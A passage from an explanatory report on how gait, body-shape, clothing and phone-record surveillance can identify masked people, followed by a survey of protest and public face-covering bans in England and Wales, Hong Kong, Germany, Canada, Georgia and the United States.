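An umbrella, which hides the face from a high camera, barely affected gait recognition. Changing clothes had a much larger effect, particularly on unfamiliar footage. On a new collection of videos, the full system recognised 83.8% of people who had changed only their bag and 15.0% of those who had changed all their clothes. Software sold as gait recognition may therefore depend heavily on what people are wearing.

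Darkness also makes people harder to identify by their walk, though less than it used to. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) found that methods based on outlines scored at most 27.3% in low light. A rival method listed in *DPAGait*, which maps points across the surface of the body, scored 63.1% at night.

A long, loose coat hides the outline but not all of the movement. *MHRGait* (2026) used body pose alone, without the outline, and ranked the right person first about 68% of the time on two collections. Someone could also change her walk by limping or putting a stone in her shoe, but the table doesn't include deliberately altered walks, so it doesn't show how well this would work. Few people could keep it up all afternoon.

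The main protection against gait recognition at present is probably the lack of a database of how named people walk. Passport and custody photos don't record this. Unless the police already have video of someone walking and know who it is, they can use gait to tell that two recordings show the same person, but not to identify that person.

### Body shape and all the cues together

Recognizing someone by body shape takes even less footage than by gait, since a single picture can show height, build and proportions, but many people have similar bodies. *TransFIRA+* (2026) tested a model that compares bodies in long-range footage. The model matched 59% of pairs showing the same person when the threshold allowed 1 false match in 1,000, but 8.5% when it allowed 1 in a million. Giving more weight to the clearest pictures raised these figures only to 62% and 10%.

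If an investigator compares one picture with 50,000 passers-by at the looser threshold, about 50 strangers will match. The stricter threshold excludes nearly all of those strangers, but it usually misses the right person too. Padding or a bulky coat can further change a person's apparent body shape, but height is hard to hide.

Combining the cues works better. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system developed under a US intelligence research programme for cameras up to a kilometre away or mounted on drones. It scores the face, gait and body shape separately, estimates how usable the face image is, and gives gait and body shape more weight when that image is poor.

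The researchers searched galleries of roughly 880 people, using video taken from long distances or steep angles. The face was visible in some clips and hidden, too blurred or otherwise unusable in others. The table first shows how often the right person was among the top 20 results. The other columns show how often the system missed people who were in the gallery when its threshold was set to falsely match 1% of people who weren't in it.

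| Cue | In the top 20, face unusable | Missed, face unusable | Missed, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| All three | 91.0% | 69.3% | 44.9% |

Hiding the face protected people well from an automatic alarm, but not from an investigator who could look through a list of candidates. The combined system missed 69.3% of people with unusable faces, even at a 1% false alarm rate, which would mean about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 passers-by. That rate is some 60 times higher than the one the National Physical Laboratory found for live face recognition in British streets. But when an investigator could look through 20 candidates, the right person was among them nine times out of ten.

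That second result depends on a small gallery that always included the right person and held long videos of everyone in it. Few police forces have such a gallery for the general public. The result is more relevant to an investigator who already has a short list of suspects, such as the known members of a protest group.

### Clothes and software that avoids the face

Software can follow a person by their clothes without a database of named photos. It takes one picture of the person and searches other recordings for people who look similar. This form of re-identification works only while the person wears the same clothes, usually for a few hours, but that is long enough to trace them from a demonstration to their home.

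The best-known product of this kind in the United States is Track, from the video analysis company Veritone. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reports that Track has 400 customers, including police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors began using it in August 2024. An investigator can specify body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, and the software assembles a timeline from footage that may come from body cameras, drones, doorbells, phones or YouTube. In May 2025, Track worked only on recorded video, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said live use was less than a year away.

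Veritone designed Track with limits on face recognition in mind. Steelberg told the magazine that the idea began with the question of what to do "if we're not allowed to track people's faces", and that Track also works when faces are hidden. Marketplace's *Police use new AI tool that can identify someone without facial features* (2025) reports that a dozen or more US states have such limits. Maine and Montana sharply restrict police use of face recognition, while San Francisco and Oakland ban nearly all of it. The Marshall Project (2025) describes Track as a way for police departments to get around these rules.

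The legal argument is that clothes are not biometric data. Veritone says Track keeps its users within privacy laws because it follows "human-like objects" without using personally identifiable information. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told MIT Technology Review that the laws don't define biometric data clearly. The term usually covers lasting features such as the face and gait, and body size falls between those and clothing. He also said that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter has a profile that hardly changes from day to day. It was unclear whether any police force was using Track in a place that bans face recognition.

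Veritone's claim that this protects privacy is weak, because a timeline that ends at someone's home or at a desk with their name on it identifies them as surely as a face match would. Veritone's description gives no error rates, so it is harder to judge how often Track follows the wrong person.

Researchers have begun to design clothes against re-identification, as they did against person detectors. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) describes a physical test of camouflage-style clothes with a computed pattern. The clothes were meant to defeat software that matches people between ordinary and infrared pictures, as a system must when it follows someone from day into night. The researchers report great success in both kinds of search, but they tested only three people, with five pictures of each kind per person. That is far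 too few people to show that the clothes would work for others. A patterned jacket may stop the software from linking a woman to an older picture in which she wore something else, but an ordinary change of clothes could do that too. She needs the software to fail to link pictures from two cameras that both film the jacket, and a bold pattern gives those pictures more in common.

A change of clothes is the most practical countermeasure, and the gait results suggest it disrupts gait recognition as well as searches by clothing. The change has to include shoes and bag and take place out of sight of cameras. If a woman in a red coat enters a public toilet and a woman of the same height leaves in a blue one two minutes later, an investigator can connect them without software.

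### Searching footage by description

An investigator may have no picture at all, only a witness who remembers a tall man with a yellow umbrella. Models of the same kind as CLIP turn pictures and written phrases into embeddings that the software can compare. The investigator types a description *d*, and the program ranks each stored picture *x* by

$$\cos\big(f_{\text{text}}(d),\,f_{\text{image}}(x)\big)$$

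The search needs a description that few people fit and a recording clear enough to show the features described. Nobody has to label the footage beforehand or predict which features will matter.

Corvin (2026) reports in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* that officers used the label of loitering to pull Flock footage of people on foot as well as in cars. This is some evidence of how readily police use such footage, but not of how accurately software finds people from a description.

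Suppose 50,000 people pass through a station in a day. If 20% wear dark coats, 10% wear white trainers and 5% carry a red rucksack, and these choices are unrelated, about 50 people will have all three. An investigator can look through 50 pictures in a few minutes. Someone who left the red rucksack at home would be one of about 1,000 people in dark coats and white trainers. Plain, common clothes are therefore the best defence against this kind of search, and they cost nothing extra.

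### Phones and payments

A mobile phone regularly connects to nearby masts, and the network operator can record which ones. Using a bank card or registered travel card creates a record of the time and place. These records don't depend on appearance, and they are usually linked to an account holder's name, which gait and clothing don't provide.

Phone records become more useful when combined with video. Suppose cameras show an unknown masked woman at three places during an afternoon. If 2,000 phones were near the first place at the right time, perhaps 40 of them were also near the second, and two of those near the third. The police could then identify her without seeing her face, though they may need a court order for the phone records. Driving may leave a similar trail, even without the number plate. *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* (Bonk, 2026) reports on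 a tool that works from driving habits.

A person can control phone and payment records better than other traces, by leaving her phone at home and paying in cash. Switching the phone off on arrival is less effective, because the network may already have recorded her journey. Police who know whom she usually travels with can also infer her location from her companions' phones.

### Whether a disguise makes its wearer easier to find

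As the station example shows, an unusual disguise can make its wearer easier to find. Dusty goggles or chevrons painted on the face may defeat face recognition, but perhaps only one person in 50,000 is wearing them. People will notice her, and a search by description can find her immediately.

The evidence that a conspicuous disguise can help identify its wearer is mostly indirect. Veritone's head of public-sector business told StateScoop that the company's Track software relies on attributes such as height or "distinguishing clothing or marks", so an unusual garment can make its wearer easier to track. Petrelli and colleagues looked for disguises that activists could wear in the street without raising alarm and could put on or switch off quickly, but didn't measure whether bystanders noticed them. To settle the question, researchers would have to send people through a real camera network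 with and without disguises and compare how long investigators took to find them.

One reply is that the problem shrinks as more people wear disguises. If 50 people in the station wore goggles, a search for goggles would return all 50 and be no more useful than the search for the coat, trainers and rucksack. This can happen with medical masks, which do little to single out a passenger in an airport where many people wear them.

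The dilution works only among people who look alike and are in the same place. Unlike ordinary masks, Bill Swearingen's adversarial patterns work against it, because every buyer gets a different one and so stands out even in a crowd of his customers.

Dressing alike also does little against gait recognition. In *DPAGait*'s tests, accuracy was 82.4% for people in uniform, compared with 85.0% in normal conditions. People in a crowd wearing identical black clothes may defeat a search by description but still be distinguishable by how they walk, at least to a system trained on similar footage.

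Another reply is that a determined investigator can find almost anyone, but disguises are still useful because they make identifying everyone slow. Suppose it takes half an hour to trace one masked demonstrator through other footage. Tracing 5,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one officer, whereas face recognition could search for 5,000 bare faces in very little time. The police would have to choose whom to trace, so disguises would protect most of the crowd from routine identification, but not the person the police most want to find.

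The argument is sound as long as the tracing takes human effort, and nobody has measured how much effort disguises add. Products like Track suggest that hidden faces do make investigators' work harder, since they pay for a substitute, but also that this difficulty is shrinking. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, told MIT Technology Review that Track was the first product he had seen that made it feasible to follow particular people on a large scale. His colleague Wessler expects the police to start combing through videos they would previously have ignored because no faces were visible.

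## Bans on hiding one's identity at protests

A disguise stands out least when many people nearby wear one, which is most likely at a protest. Protests are also where governments most often ban disguises. Anti-mask laws make it an offence to hide one's identity by covering the face, and many apply only at protests.

A law in force in England and Wales since 29 June 2026 lets police declare a temporary zone around a protest and arrest anyone in it who hides their identity, without first asking them to uncover. The ban clearly covers ordinary masks and balaclavas. It is less clear whether it covers face paint or patterned glasses, and no court appears to have decided.

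### The offence in England and Wales

Sections 157 to 159 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 set out the offence and the procedure for creating a zone. A police officer of at least the rank of inspector can designate an area if they reasonably believe that:

- a protest is taking place there or may take place;
- the protest has involved offences or is likely to; and
- designating the area is expedient to prevent or limit offences.

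The offences don't have to be violent or serious. A designation requires a march or an assembly, so one person protesting alone can't trigger it.

Under the Act, an inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours. A superintendent or more senior officer can extend this by another 24 if it seems expedient in view of offences that people have committed, or are reasonably suspected of having committed, in connection with the protest. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), includes the extension and gives a maximum of 48 hours, while a guide by the civil liberties group Liberty, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), gives only the initial 24.

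Inside the zone, a person commits an offence by "wearing or otherwise using an item that conceals their identity" in a public place. It is also an offence to use an item that conceals someone else's identity, so a man who holds up a banner to hide a friend's face from a camera could be guilty. Someone can commit the offence without taking part in the protest. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine, or both.

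Police must take all reasonable steps to tell the public about the zone, its boundaries, the offence and the hours it applies. If they don't, nobody in the zone commits the offence. But the Act doesn't require the accused to have known about the designation. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who chairs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, objected to this in the House of Lords in January 2026. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, the official record, he contrasted it with the older rules on marches, which punish only people who knew or ought to have known that police had imposed a condition.

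The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, replied that police would have to give notice in writing. However, the Act requires the officer to put only the designation itself in writing, or record it soon afterwards, and allows any reasonable form of notice to the public. A woman who walks out of a station in a scarf may therefore enter a zone that police have announced only on social media. A court might still acquit her, because English courts usually presume that a crime requires some guilty knowledge unless Parliament has excluded it.

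The three defences are that the accused used the item for their own or other people's health, for religious observance, or for their work. Hanson confirmed that the accused must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The burden is lighter for someone charged with having a flare at a protest, who only has to produce enough evidence of a reasonable excuse to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. It is hard to see why a person in a medical mask should have the heavier burden.

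People who cover their faces for religious, health or work reasons have a defence, but Liberty points out that it helps only after an arrest or when prosecutors decide whether to bring a charge. Police can therefore still arrest a woman in a niqab or a man with a weak immune system. The government's factsheet is less accurate in stating that the offence will not apply to such people. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025) records a stricter Conservative amendment, not included in the Act, that would have let people rely on a defence only if they had told the police beforehand.

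### The older power to order a mask off

Police already had a power to deal with masks under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, and the new Act leaves it in place. The table compares section 60AA with the new Act.

| | Section 60AA (1994) | Section 157 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | An officer has authorised it because activities in the area are likely to involve offences | An officer has designated the area because of a protest linked to offences |
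| Which items | Those that a constable reasonably believes someone is wearing wholly or mainly to conceal their identity | Any item that conceals identity |
| What police can do | Order the person to remove the item, and seize it | Arrest the person |
| What the offence is | Refusing to remove the item | Wearing or using the item |
| Who deals with an innocent reason | The constable, who must believe that concealment is the main purpose | The accused, who must prove a defence |

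Police say they want more powers because people take off a mask when an officer orders them to, then put it back on in another part of the crowd, where other officers can't tell who has already had an order (Whetton, 2025, *Legislating against concealing identity at protests*). The government calls this a loophole.

The loophole is narrower than it sounds because an officer can seize the mask as well as order its removal, so someone who wants to cover up again needs a spare or a scarf. The harder problem for police is reaching hundreds of masked people in a crowd one at a time. The new offence doesn't solve that, since an arrest takes longer than a seizure. Its main advantage is deterrence, because a masked protester now risks punishment as soon as she enters the zone, whereas under the old power she risked none until an officer objected.

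Strasburger also objected that the two offences carry the same maximum prison term, even though defying a police officer is more serious than wearing a scarf in a zone the wearer may not know about. Hanson replied that police must publicise the zone, but that doesn't fully answer the objection.

A person who removes a mask when told to under section 60AA avoids the offence, but a person stopped under section 157 may already have committed one. Liberty advises people to ask which power the officer is using. Byline Times' *Masks, Flares and Climbing Statues* (2026) reports that the British Transport Police and the Ministry of Defence Police can now also use section 60AA to require people to remove face coverings.

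### Portsmouth and London

The best-documented use of the new power so far was in Portsmouth, on England's south coast. On the night of 6 September 2026, after a small boat carrying migrants had landed, hundreds of anti-immigration protesters in balaclavas blocked roads there and clashed with police, as Fox (2026) reports in *Why are far-right masked men protesting at British ports?* Police banned masks at a further rally and a counter-demonstration planned for the following Saturday, according to AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests*.

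Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully* reports that protesters at both gatherings left their masks off after police warned of arrests. This is some evidence that the threat of arrest works, but police had also brought in many officers and told each side where it could gather. The people who fought police at night may also have stayed away from a daytime march.

One man, aged 76, did cover his face at the anti-immigration protest. He wore a niqab, a veil that leaves little more than the eyes visible. Hits Radio's *Three arrested in Portsmouth protest face charges* reports that prosecutors charged him with concealing his identity at a protest. He pleaded not guilty on 14 October, wearing the veil in court and lifting it briefly so the judge could confirm his identity. IBTimes UK's *'I Am Studying Islam'* (2026) reports that he is relying on the religious defence.

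Magistrates' Blog's *"Gender-Fluid" Southampton Man in Court for Wearing Burqa* (2026) probably goes too far in predicting that sensitivities about religion will make the law close to unenforceable. The man has to prove that he wore the veil for religious observance, and the court doesn't have to decide whether he is a Muslim. The case may still show how closely courts will question people about their faith, which matters much more to women who wear a niqab every day than to him.

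The Metropolitan Police used the power for events in London on 25 October, according to Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday's Events* (2026). The report cites section 158 but describes section 60AA powers, which let officers order people to remove face coverings and seize the coverings. Either the police had authorised both powers or the report confused them. A protester who relied on the report might have believed that she could keep her mask on until an officer told her to remove it.

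### Whether paint, patterned glasses or a printed shirt counts

The Act doesn't define "item" or "conceals". It doesn't mention faces or specify whether an item must hide someone's identity from people, software or both.

A scarf over the nose is plainly an item, but if police named a woman by running face recognition on footage of her wearing one, she could argue that it hadn't concealed her identity. The man in Portsmouth made a similar point when he told the court that he was not guilty because he was "in every police camera". The argument is weak because, if it succeeded, the offence would apply only to people whom the police never identified, and they can't prosecute those people. A court is more likely to ask whether someone looking at her could have told who she was.

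Face paint is harder to classify, because few people would call it an item that someone wears. Section 60AA also fits it badly, because nobody can take off face paint and hand it over. But section 157 also covers "otherwise using" an item, and a stick of face paint is an item that people use. English courts resolve real doubt about the scope of a crime in favour of the accused. The design would matter too, since a full-face skull can hide someone's identity even from her neighbours, while chevrons like those tested by Borsukiewicz and colleagues leave most features visible.

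Glasses with an adversarial pattern are clearly an item, but they leave most of the face in view, so the dispute would be over whether they conceal the wearer's identity. A prosecutor could argue that Parliament wanted to stop offenders from escaping conviction, and that police now identify many suspects by searching recordings with software. On that argument, glasses that defeat the search would conceal identity in the way that matters most.

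The opposite argument seems stronger, because in ordinary English a woman whose face is plainly visible to the officer in front of her is not concealing her identity. If fooling the software were enough to break the law, the same glasses would be legal in one town and illegal in the next, depending on which system each police force had bought. Neither the wearer nor the arresting officer could know whether the glasses were legal. But an officer needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion to make an arrest, and wearing glasses advertised as a defence against face recognition makes those grounds easier to establish.

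Ordinary sunglasses worn with a cap can hide much of the face, and section 157 has no exception for people who wear them because of the sun. Under section 60AA, by contrast, an officer would have to believe that the person was wearing them mainly to conceal their identity.

A shirt with a printed pattern is the least likely to fall under these bans, because it leaves the face bare. Bill Swearingen's neck tube would probably fall under them if worn over the nose.

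### The dispute over the ban

The government argues that some protesters cover their faces so that they can commit crimes without being convicted. Dal Babu, a former chief superintendent in the Metropolitan Police, welcomed the Act for this reason in GB News' *Protesters who climb on national memorials to face prison*, citing demonstrators who use anonymity to attack officers. Hanson told the Lords that the law doesn't ban masks at every protest, and that he expected it not to affect most peaceful protests.

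Whetton replies that British protests are overwhelmingly peaceful. He notes that police made nearly 500 arrests at a pro-Palestinian protest on 4 October 2025, only one of them for common assault, and arrested 24 people for violence at a right-wing rally of about 150,000. But people in masks are harder to arrest, so these figures may understate what they did. The Act's threshold for a mask ban is also low. Most of those arrested on 4 October had held signs supporting Palestine Action, a group the government had banned. A silent, seated protest of that kind involves hundreds of offences, so it could meet the threshold.

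Strasburger also worried that an officer could meet the threshold for designating a zone by predicting that people would commit the offence of hiding their identity. That seems unlikely for the first designation, since covering the face is not an offence under section 157 until a zone exists. The problem is more serious when police extend the zone for a second day. A superintendent can do this because of offences in connection with the protest, and the wording does not exclude the offence of wearing a mask in the zone, so police could extend a ban merely because some people had ignored it.

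The strongest objections concern people who have good reasons to stay anonymous but no defence under the Act. Strasburger listed critics of hostile foreign states who fear for their families, employees who don't want their employer to know their politics, people who criticise their own religious communities, and survivors of sexual violence. He also included people who don't want face recognition software to scan them. Liberty adds doxxing, the publication of someone's private details online, and people who wear the keffiyeh, a scarf that symbolises support for Palestinians. Of the common reasons on the two lists, the Act accepts only illness and religion.

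When Strasburger asked what such people should do, Hanson answered that they could decide whether to protest, and that this did not curtail their right to do so. This is a poor answer for an exile whose relatives live under the government she is protesting against, because she must either show her face and put them at risk or stay at home. The limits on time and place help her only if police use the power sparingly, and the Act leaves that largely to them.

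The fear of surveillance has some basis. Whetton cites the case of John Catt, a peaceful anti-war campaigner in his nineties, who discovered that police held 66 records of his attendance at protests. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2019 that keeping them indefinitely had violated his right to privacy. However, Whetton wrote in November 2025 that, according to the head of the Metropolitan Police, the force had not yet used live face recognition at protests. That does not rule out searching protest footage afterwards.

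### The human-rights test

Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of expression and peaceful assembly. A government can restrict both, but the restriction must have a clear basis in law and serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime or disorder. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, meaning it must meet a pressing need and go no further than that need justifies. The Act plainly has a legitimate aim. Any challenge would probably focus on whether the Act is necessary, and perhaps on whether its undefined terms are clear enough.

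In two judgments, the European court ruled in favour of protesters who had covered their faces. In *Ibragimova v Russia* (2022), a woman had protested alone against the convictions of members of the punk group Pussy Riot, wearing a green knitted balaclava like theirs. The court found a violation of Article 10 because the Russian courts had ignored what the balaclava meant. In *Russ v Germany* (2025), German courts had treated a man's home-made plastic visor, which bore the words "smash capitalism", as a forbidden "protective weapon" and convicted him. The European court found a violation of Article 11 because the German courts had not examined whether the visor actually threatened public safety.

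Both judgments fault national courts for convicting someone without looking closely at what that person wore and why, but neither makes mask bans unlawful in general. Section 157 is hard to square with this because it leaves a magistrate little room to consider those questions. The Act has no general defence of reasonable excuse, and making a political point is not one of the three purposes it accepts. A protester in a crow costume and plague-doctor mask, like those environmental campaigners have worn outside banks, would have to rely directly on her Convention rights.

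Guidelines from the Venice Commission (the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law) and the human-rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe advise against routine bans on face coverings where there is "no demonstrable evidence of imminent violence". The Act requires only that some offence is likely. Six UN special rapporteurs also criticised the proposal, arguing that a mask is not a sign of violent intent and that the right to privacy includes taking part in protests anonymously. British judges may consider these opinions but are not bound by them.

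The government has a reasonable reply in British case law. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ban on protests around abortion clinics in Northern Ireland. It held that lawmakers can balance competing rights when they define an offence, so that courts need not do so again for every defendant. Ministers can argue that the Act does this through its time limit, its conditions for designation and its defences. But the clinic zones protect patients at a few fixed addresses, whereas police can create a mask-free zone around almost any protest where they expect people to break the law. A challenge to a particular designation, such as one based on minor offences at a peaceful march, is therefore more likely to succeed than a challenge to the Act as a whole.

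### Hong Kong, Germany, Canada and Georgia

Other governments have set different limits. Whetton notes that bans have often followed periods of intense protest, as in Hong Kong in 2019.

**Hong Kong**'s government used emergency powers to ban face coverings in October 2019, during months of pro-democracy protests. The ban applies to lawful marches and meetings as well as unlawful ones. Violators face up to a year in prison and a fine of HK$25,000. The regulation forbids coverings likely to prevent identification and expressly includes paint, whose status the British Act leaves unclear. A lower court ruled the ban unconstitutional within weeks, but the Court of Final Appeal upheld it in full in December 2020, reasoning that masks had emboldened violent protesters and that peaceful gatherings could quickly turn violent. The ban still applied in 2023, after the city had ended its Covid mask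 mandate.

**Germany** has banned disguises at outdoor assemblies since 1985, and police don't have to designate an area first. The federal law applies to an appearance that is suited to preventing identification and, in the circumstances, intended to do so. "Appearance" is broad enough to include paint, and perhaps glasses designed to defeat police software, but the prosecution must show the intention. The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Since 2006 the states have been able to pass their own assembly laws, and several have, so the rules vary by state. Courts have disagreed about protesters who covered their faces to stop far-right opponents from photographing them, not to hide from the police.

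**Canada's** federal law punishes disguise at a protest only when the gathering itself is unlawful. Since 2013, someone who takes part in a riot while wearing a mask or other disguise to conceal their identity, without a lawful excuse, has faced up to ten years in prison. The maximum is five years for an unlawful assembly, meaning one that gives people nearby reasonable grounds to fear a serious disturbance of the peace. These penalties are far heavier than the British one, but the exile who fears her own government would be safer from prosecution under the Canadian law, at least until the people around her turned violent.

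**Georgia** has used a mask ban and face recognition against the same protests. Daily demonstrations began in the capital, Tbilisi, in November 2024, after the government put off talks on joining the European Union. The authorities used street cameras with face recognition to identify people who had blocked the road, and fined many of them 5,000 lari each, more than two months' average pay. The fines could come weeks later. Parliament banned face coverings at protests in December 2024, at first with a fine as the penalty. In October 2025 it raised the penalty to as much as 15 days' detention, with prison for repeat offenders. Whetton notes that the Venice Commission has recommended removing the ban.

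## General bans on covering the face in public

Some laws restrict face coverings in public even when there is no protest. They differ mainly in what a prosecutor has to prove. In most of the United States, people who cover their faces are usually guilty only if they meant to hide their identity. In Kazakhstan, France and Switzerland, a person's reason matters only if it falls under one of the listed exceptions.

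The American approach protects people who cover their faces because of the cold or an illness. It gives less protection to someone who covers her face to avoid cameras, because that motive may make her guilty.

### American laws and the Ku Klux Klan

New York banned masked gatherings in 1845, according to Gotham Gazette, when tenant farmers in disguise were attacking officials sent to enforce the payment of rent. Most other American mask laws date from the first half of the twentieth century and the early 1950s, and were aimed at the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation whose hooded members beat and murdered people. Georgia passed its law in 1951. In *Daniels v. State* (1994), the Supreme Court of Georgia noted that victims of masked Klansmen had been unable to help the police identify their attackers.

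The Anti-Defamation League's *State Level Anti-Klan Statutory Provisions* (2005) counted 14 states where wearing a mask in public was a crime. Several states have since changed their laws. Georgia's law, as FMG Law quotes it, applies to a "mask, hood, or device" that hides any part of the face in a way that conceals the wearer's identity. It has exceptions for safety equipment, sport, theatre, and holiday costumes worn on the holiday itself. Breaking the law is a misdemeanor in Georgia, but the same conduct is a felony in Virginia, punishable by up to five years in prison.

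A federal law from 1870 is much narrower. It punishes two or more people who go in disguise on a public road, or on someone else's property, to stop a person from exercising a constitutional right.

### The First Amendment dispute

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects free speech, and Klan members have used it to challenge mask laws. In Georgia, police arrested Shade Miller Jr. for appearing in public in Klan robes and a mask. He admitted wearing the mask but argued that the law was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Clarke (1990), in *State v. Miller*, upheld the law but narrowed it. As GeorgiaPol's *A Student Wearing Traditional Muslim Clothing Is Challenged* (2016) notes in quoting the decision, the prosecution has to prove two things:

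- The wearer intended to conceal their identity.
- The wearer knew, or should have known, that wearing the mask would give people reasonable cause to fear intimidation, threats or violence.

The court also reasoned that the law left the Klan other ways to stay anonymous. SPLC's *Unmasking the Klan* explains that members could still meet secretly, wear hoods on private property and keep their names and addresses to themselves.

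A dissenting justice of the Supreme Court of Georgia objected that the majority had in effect treated every Klan mask as a threat because of the Klan's history. Miller had been protesting peacefully against the mask law itself, and under the majority's reasoning no Klansman could do that in a mask. The objection is a good one for Miller, but the court's narrow reading of the law still protects most other people, because an ordinary scarf has no such history. In *Daniels*, the same court found too little evidence of intent to support a conviction. LLRMI's *Hutzel v. State* (2025) describes a more recent appeal, in which a convicted man argued that nothing showed he had meant to threaten anyone or had recklessly ignored the risk of doing so.

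The other leading case began when a Klan group wanted to hold a masked rally in New York City. By then the 1845 law punished people who gathered in public while masked or "in any manner disguised by unusual or unnatural attire or facial alteration", except at masquerade parties and similar entertainment. Baer (2002), in *Church of Amer. Knights of Ku Klux Klan v. Kerik*, declared the law unconstitutional. According to NYCLU, the civil liberties group whose lawyers brought the case, the judge's main reason was that the law allowed masks for entertainment but not for persuasion. Baer also found that the city had enforced the law against the Klan but not against similar groups, according to Prison Legal News' *Ban on Public Speaking While Masked Held Unconstitutional*.

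In *Church of the American Knights of the Ku Klux Klan v. Kerik* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers New York ruled for the city on appeal. FindLaw's *The Ku Klux Klan Versus the NYPD* quotes the court's reasoning that the robe and hood already showed whom the wearers supported, so the mask's expressive force was "redundant". The judges also refused to extend the right to anonymous speech to hiding one's face at a demonstration. The US Supreme Court then declined to hear the case (The New York Sun, *Supreme Court Turns Down N.Y. Klan Case*), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

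Other courts have reached the opposite result. In *Ghafari v. Municipal Court* (1978), a California appeals court struck down a state mask law after police had arrested masked Iranians who were protesting at their country's consulate in San Francisco and feared reprisals if their government recognised them. In *American Knights of the Ku Klux Klan v. City of Goshen* (1999), a federal judge in Indiana struck down a city's mask ban because the group's members risked harassment if they were identified.

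These courts disagree about whether hiding one's face is part of speaking anonymously. The Supreme Court has protected a civil rights group's membership list and the right to hand out unsigned leaflets. The usual argument against extending that protection to masks is that a mask ban only makes demonstrators show their faces, as most people in public do, without making them give their names.

Face recognition weakens that reply. In 1990, a bare face identified a demonstrator mainly to people who already knew her. Police can now search every face in a photograph of a crowd and produce something close to a membership list, a possibility none of these rulings considered. A court might still answer that the remedy is to restrict the software rather than allow masks.

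### Nassau County's Mask Transparency Act

Nassau County, on Long Island just east of New York City, adopted its own ban in August 2024. All 12 Republicans in the county legislature voted for it and the seven Democrats abstained, according to *Nassau County Enacts Face Mask Ban, First of Its Kind Post-Pandemic* (Schneid, 2024). Supporters cited masked protests over the war between Israel and Hamas.

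The Mask Transparency Act applies to anyone in a public place who wears a mask or facial covering that disguises the face or voice "with the intent to conceal the identity of the wearer". It also covers private property if the owner or tenant hasn't consented. But the wearer commits an offence only if he or she also does one of the following:

- stays or gathers in public with other people who are disguised in the same way, or knowingly helps them to gather;
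- acts with the intent to use force or threats to interfere with someone's legal rights;
- acts with the intent to intimidate, threaten, abuse or harass someone;
- does something that could reasonably lead to a civil or criminal case, and wants to avoid identification in that case.

The first condition closely follows the old New York law. The other three closely follow conditions that Florida added to its mask law after the state's highest court struck it down in 1980 for covering too much innocent behaviour.

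The maximum penalty is a year in jail, a $1,000 fine or both. Suppose a woman walks to the shops alone with a scarf over her face to hide her identity from cameras. She has probably committed no offence. If three friends wearing scarves for the same reason join her on a bench, the first condition could make all four guilty.

The Act exempts coverings that people wear for their own health or safety, for religious or cultural purposes, or for holidays and similar events. NYCLU's *Your Rights to Wear a Mask in New York* points out that the health exception doesn't cover a man with the flu who wears a mask only to protect others. Because he doesn't intend to hide who he is, the guide goes too far in concluding that he may not wear it in public. Police can order people to remove a mask during a traffic stop or when officers reasonably suspect a crime.

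Two residents with disabilities challenged the Act a week after it became law. They wore medical masks because an infection could kill them, and they feared that police would arrest them anyway. In *G.B. v. Nassau County*, Azrack (2024) dismissed their lawsuit for lack of standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. To challenge a criminal law before anyone enforces it against them, people must show that they plan to do something it arguably forbids. The Act didn't apply to these two because they wore masks for their health, not to hide their identity. The judge held that fearing that police might misapply the law was not enough.

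The ruling therefore didn't decide whether the Act is valid. Disability Rights New York argued in its complaint, *G.B. v. Nassau County* (2024), that the state allowed masks when it repealed its own ban, so a county couldn't forbid them again. The judge didn't rule on that argument, and the lawsuit included no First Amendment claim. O'Hara and Claflin's case record, *G.B. v. Nassau County* (2024), last updated in October 2026, lists nothing after the judgment.

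A better plaintiff would be someone who wants to gather with other masked people so that cameras can't identify them. But she would have to tell a court that she plans to do what the county forbids.

The first three arrests under the Act involved a knife, an attempted break-in and a protest, according to Marcelo (2024), in *Pro-Palestinian protester wearing keffiyeh charged*. Police accused the protester, Xavier Roa, 26, of hiding his face behind a keffiyeh while leading chants outside a synagogue. He told officers he wore the scarf in solidarity with Palestinians. Prosecutors dropped the charge in November 2024 because they could not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, according to Marcelo's *Charges dropped against pro-Palestinian protester arrested under mask ban*.

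Newsday's *County exec mum on dismissal of protester case*, an opinion column, suggests that police may struggle to enforce the Act against anyone whose face covering looks like traditional dress. No court appears to have ruled on the Act's validity since. If one does, someone wearing a keffiyeh would have a stronger free speech argument than the Klan had for its masks, because the keffiyeh itself conveys the message and a court could hardly call it redundant.

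### Whether avoiding face recognition counts as intent

No American court appears to have decided whether someone who covers her face only to avoid face recognition intends to "conceal her identity". The ordinary meaning of the words suggests that she does, because she is trying to stop software from identifying her. Neither Georgia's law nor Nassau County's requires that she hide from everyone or that she be hiding wrongdoing.

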